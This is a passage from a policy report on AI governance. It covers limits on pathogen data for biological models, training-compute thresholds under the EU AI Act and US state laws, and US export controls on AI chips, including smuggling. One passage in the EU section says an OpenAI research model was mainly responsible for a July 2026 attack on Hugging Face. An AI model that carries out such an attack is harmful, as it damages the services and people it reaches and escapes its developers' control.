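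Other laws require developers to disclose what they trained on. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from and how they cleaned or modified it. Under the EU AI Act, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a similar summary since August 2025. Both laws respond in large part to concerns about copyright and personal data. Neither clearly covers specialised biological models, though *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU's rules should apply to ESM3.

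Disclosure rules don't keep any data out of a model, since a developer could train on every existing pathogen dataset and comply by reporting it. But they can support a restriction, because a regulator can't enforce a ban on certain data without records of what developers used. A public summary is too coarse to reveal a few hundred virus genomes in a training set of trillions of letters. A detailed public list might point people to the most hazardous data, so developers should probably give detailed records to the regulator in confidence.

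In 2026, governments acted on biological risks mostly by means other than restricting data. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) describes an August policy on which studies of dangerous pathogens the US government will fund. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the policy's wording is too vague. The Pathogen Data Board would have to solve the same problem for data. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for using AI to strengthen the UK's defences against biological threats.

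US guidance for federally funded research still favours depositing data in open repositories, but the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the guidance allows sensitive data to be protected. Funding agencies might be able to use that exception for the most dangerous pathogen data without waiting for a new law.

### Objections to restricting pathogen data

#### Much of the data is already public

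This is true of most virus sequences, and no law could recall them, so Bloomfield and colleagues limit their rules to new data. Their case depends on future experiments, and Righetti and colleagues point out that drug companies and research funders are investing in new biological datasets. A restriction adopted now would therefore cover more of the useful data each year.

The reply works only if the new data adds something important. If larger models can learn dangerous properties from public sequences, the proposal would not restrict the main source of that knowledge, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would then have to revise the framework. AI agents might also assemble new datasets from results scattered across published papers, and a rule that applies when scientists collect data would probably not cover these.

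#### It would slow work on vaccines and disease surveillance

Vaccine and surveillance researchers need some of the same data. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes a model of the COVID-19 virus that combined viral sequences with data on how fast each variant had spread and laboratory measurements of how well variants evaded antibodies. Much of that information would belong in the upper levels if scientists collected it today for a new virus.

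Secure research environments would let such work continue, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for one that small laboratories could use. Organising the data better might even help some researchers. Judd (2026) argues in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that American biological data is badly fragmented, and proposes managed access as part of the solution.

The exception for outbreaks is harder to get right. Sharing data matters most in the first weeks of an outbreak, when officials may not know whether it is significant, and a board that had to meet and vote could easily act too late. Lifting the controls automatically when a health authority declares an emergency would be safer, although even the declaration could come after the period when sharing is most useful.

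The burden also depends on how much data the rules cover. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, calls it an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens alone would be enough.

#### Other countries could collect the data themselves

If a laboratory abroad ran the same experiments and published the results, American restrictions would burden American scientists without any benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They hope that shared fear of biological weapons will lead governments to cooperate.

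The United States may have some time to persuade them. Most of the data in the upper levels comes from the US, according to the notes to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with two of the proposal's authors. That lead may not last, and restrictions could encourage other governments to build private collections. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that state-controlled datasets already make it difficult for outsiders to judge what a model can do.

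A hostile state with its own secure laboratories could produce the measurements it wants, so restricting pathogen data would mainly hinder small groups, which would have to get their data from others.

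## Legal duties triggered by training compute

Governments have gone further with compute than with data. The European Union (EU), California and New York have passed laws that put extra duties on a developer once training a model takes more than a set number of FLOP. Developers may exceed these training-compute thresholds, but they must then do things such as assess the model's risks and report serious incidents.

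### How the EU's threshold works

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has applied to makers of large models since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act against them through its AI Office.

Training compute helps define the two groups of models the Act deals with. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language or make images or video from text. The figure is only a guide. A chess program trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP isn't general-purpose, because it can do only one thing.

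A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, these are mainly models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such abilities are hard to judge directly, so the law presumes a model has them if its training, including post-training, took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. GPT-3, at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, would fall only in the general-purpose group. Llama 3.1 405B, at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, exceeds the higher threshold, and Grok 4 exceeds it about fiftyfold.

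The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four extra duties for these models. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect both the model and the computers that hold it. Open-source models are not exempt. The duties last for the model's whole life, which in the Commission's view begins with the main pretraining run, so they apply during development.

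A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. Good safeguards don't count as a reason, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

#### Notice before training

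A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will do so. Companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before pretraining starts.

Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The standard formula gives

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

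The company would have to give notice before the run begins. With 150 billion parameters, the estimate would be $9 \times 10^{24}$ and no notice would be due yet. But the company would have to keep counting, and post-training that added about 11% would bring the model to the threshold.

In the notice, the company gives its estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it worked out the estimate. It doesn't need permission and can go ahead without waiting for a reply. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

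The Act is less clear about models that never leave the company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when the model is essential to a service the company sells. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the Act may or may not cover it.

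#### People who modify a model

The Commission treats someone who further trains another developer's model as a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which very few organisations could afford. Cursor's Composer 1.5 is a rare case that probably exceeds the limit, because its post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

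The rule exempts thousands of small businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. It also exempts nearly everyone who might restore a dangerous ability, because undoing data filtering can take a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. This gap may matter less than it seems, since someone trying to restore such an ability is unlikely to notify the Commission anyway. But it leaves the original developer as the only one the law can realistically hold to account, so the developer has to think about later training before publishing the weights.

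#### Changing the figure

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

The European Commission included a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold does not seem to have changed so far. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of July 27, 2026, still lists $10^{25}$.

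### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

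The EU delayed other parts of the Act in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. While the package was being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay didn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

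The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their extra duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and has seen the process from their side.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests came soon after a series of security incidents at leading AI companies. OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act of the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules by early December.

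This is modest but useful evidence for thresholds. The Commission already had a legal route to information about an accident inside an American company, and it didn't first have to prove that the model was dangerous. It is less clear whether the Commission can make good use of that information. The new enforcement team has 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare cites a recommendation that the staff supervising general-purpose models should grow to at least 160 by 2030. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within the EU that enforcement was slow and underfunded.

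### Thresholds in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, their measures for protecting the weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was $10^{23}$ FLOP. The larger version of Evo 2 took about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the standard formula, well above that lower threshold, while AlphaFold 2 would have stayed below it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

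California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) traces how its definition of a covered model grew more complicated. At first the bill covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The final version also required the computing to cost more than $100 million, and added models fine-tuned with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million.

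Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. One of his objections was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

California then passed a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. It kept the threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, including compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers based on how much they had spent on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's law.

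| Rule | Training compute | Further condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | None, and the Commission can add smaller models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Above $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for mainly biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Above $10^{26}$ | Computing cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
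| California SB 53 | Above $10^{26}$ | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above $10^{26}$ | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The two state laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines. A developer normally has 15 days to report a serious safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

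As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law with a compute threshold. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to put models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP through a federal testing programme before deployment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. A federal law could also override state laws.

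The gap between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP has a large effect on which models are covered. By Anthropic's account, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, so they are not "frontier models" under California's law, although some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic may still have duties as a company, because training a single larger model is enough to make it a frontier developer. But California's requirement to publish a safety report before releasing a frontier model would not apply to the models below the threshold.

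### Why lawmakers use a compute figure

Lawmakers want to regulate dangerous models, but no one has a simple way to measure danger. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a training-compute threshold is currently one of the best options for identifying models that may be high-risk. Every model needs compute, more compute generally produces a more capable model, and compute can be measured objectively as a single number. Most importantly for early intervention, a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test.

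A high compute threshold also spares small developers. At the speed Meta reported for Llama, $10^{25}$ FLOP takes one H100 chip about 6.9 million hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a run of that size costs roughly $14 million, and a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP costs roughly $140 million. A university laboratory or a new company is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that only a few companies would manage frontier runs, each only once or twice a year, so a regulator would have few companies to monitor.

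Developers can measure training compute more easily than governments can check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the existing rules rely on what companies report. No regulator has an independent technical way to confirm a total or find an undeclared run. This may not be a serious problem with well-known companies, since their cloud bills, staff and model size would make a large lie risky, but it would be a bigger problem with a company that is trying to hide.

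### How a fixed figure loses force

A threshold in law stays the same while the compute needed for a given ability falls. If that compute falls by a factor $r$ every year, an ability that first took $C_0$ needs

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years. Assume a threefold fall each year, which is within the wide range of existing estimates. An ability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP when the law was passed then takes

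$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

two years later. A new model with the same ability is now well below the threshold, even though it is no less dangerous than the first one. After a little over four years, the ability needs only $10^{23}$ FLOP, which is where the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose at all.

To keep covering models with that ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ after two years. The rules would then apply to many more developers, including some who could barely afford the paperwork.

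But the Act is about the most advanced models, and under the Commission's guidelines this does not mean a fixed level of ability. Compute for frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to stay at the same distance from the frontier should rise to $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ over the same two years. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 225.

How the compute threshold should be updated depends on what the law is for. If it targets a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold should fall over time, because the danger doesn't shrink when better models appear. A threshold meant to catch unknown abilities that no earlier model had should rise with the frontier. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps with the first, but the Commission can use it only on models it knows about.

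Leaving the threshold unchanged also burdens the small office that has to answer each exemption request. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by June 2025. As more companies exceed the threshold with models that are no longer close to the frontier, more of them can reasonably ask for an exemption.

### A filter, not a measure of danger

The best-known critique is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), in which the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that existing compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker's argument is that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. A model's abilities also depend on how people use it after training.

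Several Claude models from 2026 are more capable than Grok 4, although they probably took far less training compute. Specialised biological models can be worrying even when they are too small for any general compute threshold to catch. Developers can also make capable general models below a threshold.

Supporters of compute thresholds usually accept these points and propose using the thresholds more narrowly. In a 2024 paper on training-compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that a threshold should be a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators should use other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same conclusion and want every threshold to come with a way of updating it, but Heim also helped to write their article, so the two papers are not fully independent. *The California Report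 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, says that lawmakers should not use training compute alone and that it may work best as a cheap first screen.

This is a good reply as long as the filter places little burden on the companies it wrongly catches. A company that wrongly falls above the EU's threshold has to send a notice, argue its case, and meanwhile carry out tests that a careful developer would probably do anyway. The same error would be far more serious if the threshold marked a ban on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes treaty proposals that would impose such a ban, with thresholds between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP.

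The reply is weaker for models that a filter misses. A dangerous model below the threshold gets no closer look, however well the larger models are tested. Hooker's objection therefore still applies to any law that relies on compute to find *all* the models worth examining. It applies less to the EU's law than to California's, because the EU's threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can add models that fall below it.

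### What happens after training

Training compute also doesn't measure how much compute a model uses during inference, when it is running. A model may do better when it reasons for longer, and may be able to do much more when it can use tools and keep notes between tasks. Ansari compared the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none attached a duty to inference.

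A model could therefore be screened once by its training compute and then become more capable as people find better ways to run it. The EU's rules partly cover this by requiring providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing them after release, but no one has that duty for a model below the threshold.

Ansari then rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, such as logging requests or cutting off a user. Large commercial providers that cooperate already had the basic technology for 15 of them. None of the 20 was good enough against a state that ran the model itself and wanted to evade control. Further training can also remove safeguards built into a model. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked only seven and agreed exactly on five.

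Monitoring inference would intrude much more than counting training compute. A regulator needs to know about only a few very large training runs a year, but monitoring inference would mean looking for patterns in a vast number of small requests, many of them private. It seems reasonable to ask developers to test their models with plenty of inference compute and good tools before release. Such tests would catch some of the same problems without anyone having to read users' messages.

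### Spending and tested capability as triggers

A law could base duties on a developer's total spending instead of the compute used to train a single model. Final training runs use only a minority of a developer's compute, so total spending is a better measure of how much work a company is doing. Such a law would also cover a company that stays at the frontier without any very large training run, which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks is possible.

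The revenue conditions in California and New York are a cruder version of this idea. Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, but a well-funded company that hasn't sold anything yet has none. The condition applies in addition to the compute threshold, so it can only narrow the law. A company with no model above $10^{26}$ FLOP isn't covered, however high its revenue.

A company's spending is a poor indicator of what it is building, because it could spend billions on models for driving cars or recommending videos. The California report is generally sceptical of thresholds based only on the developer's characteristics.

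The most direct trigger would be what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have their own policies defining levels of ability at which they strengthen security and restrict use. A government could write similar levels into law, for instance by requiring tight security for any model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon.

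Such tests measure more directly what worries governments, but they cost more and leave more room for dispute. At present, companies mostly decide for themselves which tests to run, how hard to try to bring out an ability, and what score is too high. A government would still need a rule for choosing which of the many thousands of models to test, and compute is an inexpensive way to choose most of them.

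Above all, nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can forecast a model's abilities from smaller training runs, and the Commission accepts such forecasts when a company contests a model's classification. But particular skills are hard to predict. A law based only on tested capability would lose the advance notice that a compute or spending figure can give.

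## United States controls on AI chips

Unlike training-compute thresholds, American export controls are meant to stop some buyers, especially Chinese companies, from getting advanced chips. No other government has controlled compute on this scale, and after four years there is some evidence about the effects.

### How the United States reaches chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, mostly with American design software, and pays other companies to make them. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and etching and inspection tools largely from American and Japanese firms. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.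 A packaging plant, usually in Taiwan, joins the memory to the processor. Other manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers for data centres.

Most of these steps have only a few suppliers, and almost all of them are in the US or allied countries. A Chinese chip designer that loses access to any one of them has a serious problem, even if it can do everything else itself.

The *foreign direct product rule* lets the US act on steps that happen abroad. Export law normally covers goods that leave a country's own territory. Under this rule, a chip made in Taiwan also falls under US law if it was made with certain American technology or software (or equipment derived from them), is powerful enough to be on the US control list, and is going to a place or company that the rule covers. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so nearly every advanced chip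 meets the first condition. A foreign manufacturer that ignored the rule could lose the American tools and servicing it depends on.

In October 2023, the US put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that any foundry making chips for these companies then needed an American licence to deliver the chips. This requirement cut a Chinese company off from a Taiwanese factory without the need for a Taiwanese law.

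This power is limited because a foreign toolmaker can reduce its use of American technology, so Washington has also had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own exports. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a proposal, backed by some senators, to compel both countries to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

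### Four years of changing rules

#### The first controls and the chips designed around them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on October 7, 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The chip limits applied only to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly.

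The October 2023 rule removed that option by dropping the test of data exchange. It relies mainly on *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

$$989.5 \times 16 \approx 15{,}832$$

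The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both. The main TPP limit was 4,800, with lower limits for chips that had high performance for their area. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the lower limits of 2,400.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Sold from 2023, restricted that October |
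| H20 | 2,368 | Sold from 2024, blocked in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Too powerful for case-by-case review |

In December 2024, the US added controls on high-bandwidth memory and, in the same package, extended its control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes these controls as part of a series of rules issued around the change of president.

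#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious of these rules was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the outgoing Biden administration published on January 15, 2025. Earlier controls covered China and a limited group of other countries, but this one required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access, arms-embargoed countries almost none, and most other countries a national allowance of 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

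The rule had exceptions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, small amounts of compute could go anywhere except arms-embargoed countries, and approved American and allied companies could build data centres around the world under a single authorisation. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models.

Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. Until then, exporters were unsure which of the older controls still applied, so on May 31, 2026 BIS issued guidance reminding them that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they take delivery. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023.

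#### What China may buy

The United States tightened and loosened its limits on direct sales to China several times. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 there. That summer the administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January, BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. One condition limits the volume of a product going to China to half of what its maker sells in the US. The rule made the H200 available, at least in principle, even though it is well above the 2023 limit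 and has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which the US had blocked only nine months earlier.

Trade negotiations had some influence on these reversals. In late 2025, the US suspended for a year a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a firm on it. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that, in exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products require. Companies can't plan around a control that a government can trade away as they would around a fixed safety limit, though such a control may still be useful.

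### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a restricted chip could usually rent one in another country, such as Malaysia. The chip stayed there and only data crossed the border. Export law was written for physical shipments and didn't clearly cover such rentals.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows the data centre will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule also covers companies from other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and a company's origin depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. One that was already serving them when the rule took effect must get a licence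 by February 17, 2027, or may face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media.

The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The exemption probably gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

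Unusually, the rule did not originate at BIS. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

#### What 12 million units of processing performance can do

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a total of 12,000,000 TPP, at one data centre or across several that share work as a single system. In H100s, that is

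$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758\ \text{chips}$$

With the newer B200 it is about 333 chips. If 758 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, roughly what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, they would perform

$$758 \times (9.895 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (3.154 \times 10^{7}) \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The last number in the product is the number of seconds in a year. The total is just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, though training in 8-bit numbers could nearly double it. At the 16-bit rate, Llama 3.1 405B would take about four years to train and Grok 4 about 53, so the limit rules out a frontier-scale pretraining run at any one unlicensed site.

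A developer can do some substantial work with 758 chips. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 758 chips. V3 came out in December 2024 and is far behind today's best models, but it had a large effect on the industry at the time. Renting 758 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million.

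The thresholds in European and Californian law count the operations used to train one model, while the 12,000,000 TPP figure measures how much hardware is available at once. A regulator can check it from a list of chips and customers without knowing what anyone is training, but it also covers customers who only run models.

The limit probably affects pretraining more than other work. Pretraining needs large numbers of chips that constantly exchange data, so it is hard to split between unconnected sites. Answering users' questions (inference) and generating attempts for reinforcement learning are much easier to divide. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a prediction that Chinese developers will move training to China and keep inference abroad.

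Some effects came quickly. The same summary cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, that companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in cloud business by early December. Nvidia had already begun tightening its own policy. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on November 9 that Nvidia's partners had to have at least 51% non-Chinese business. Neither the estimate nor the policy shows how much computing power Chinese developers will lose, because some may find licensed or domestic replacements.

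### Smuggling and enforcement

Large numbers of chips have also reached China illegally. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. That is enough power for about 1.2 million H100s, not counting cooling. For comparison, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

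Some of the evidence comes from public trade data. China records about 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Some mismatch is normal, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But Nanos and colleagues conclude that a meaningful share of the goods are AI chips, because servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers.

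Nanos and colleagues estimate the value visible in 2026 trade statistics at about $11 billion or more. That would buy fewer than 400,000 chips at around $30,000 each, a typical price for an H100. Most of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore come from earlier years or from sources that SemiAnalysis keeps for paying customers. The firm sells data on this subject. Its estimate is good evidence that smuggling is large, but weaker evidence for the precise amount.

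Nvidia long denied that significant smuggling was happening. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which the company denies. Huang had briefly lost his post in November after scrutiny of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang (2026), in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also said that no company could stop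 smuggling alone, and that Nvidia had developed software to help detect it and created the post of chief compliance officer. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

His two main claims can both be true, because a seller may obey the law and still lose track of a chip after several resales. But the admission undermines Nvidia's earlier assurances, which had been one of the arguments against stricter rules.

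The government was also slow to act. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, at least five months after the investigation began. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay was due to diplomacy, and knowing exactly where the chips were would not have prevented it.

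### What the controls have changed

#### China's stock of chips

Epoch AI estimates that the US accounts for 72% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 and China for about 10%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. These records can't be used to count the chips China makes for itself or to trace where smuggled servers end up, so those parts of the estimate must be based on something else.

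China's small share doesn't prove that the controls worked, because China would almost certainly have had less compute than the US without them. American technology companies have spent far more on data centres than anyone else. All countries other than the US and China together acquired only about 18%, even though many of them could buy American chips fairly freely.

The effect of the controls shows more clearly in the quality of China's chips. China acquired about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere (10/18, or about 0.56, compared with 90/82, or about 1.10). The controls probably caused most of this difference, because Chinese companies wanted better chips and paid high prices for smuggled ones. Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips may explain some of it.

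Growth rates help convert these gaps into time. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both countries grew at that rate, China would reach today's American total after

$$t = \frac{\ln(72/10)}{\ln 3.3} \approx 1.65\ \text{years}$$

or about 20 months. Having chips half as powerful accounts for one doubling, about seven of those months. This is only a rough guide to what the controls achieved. It assumes that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought the same number of chips, when they might have bought more of them or, because better chips cost more, fewer. It also leaves out much of the compute they rented abroad. The gap in hardware is still widening, too. The US share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

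#### China's own chips

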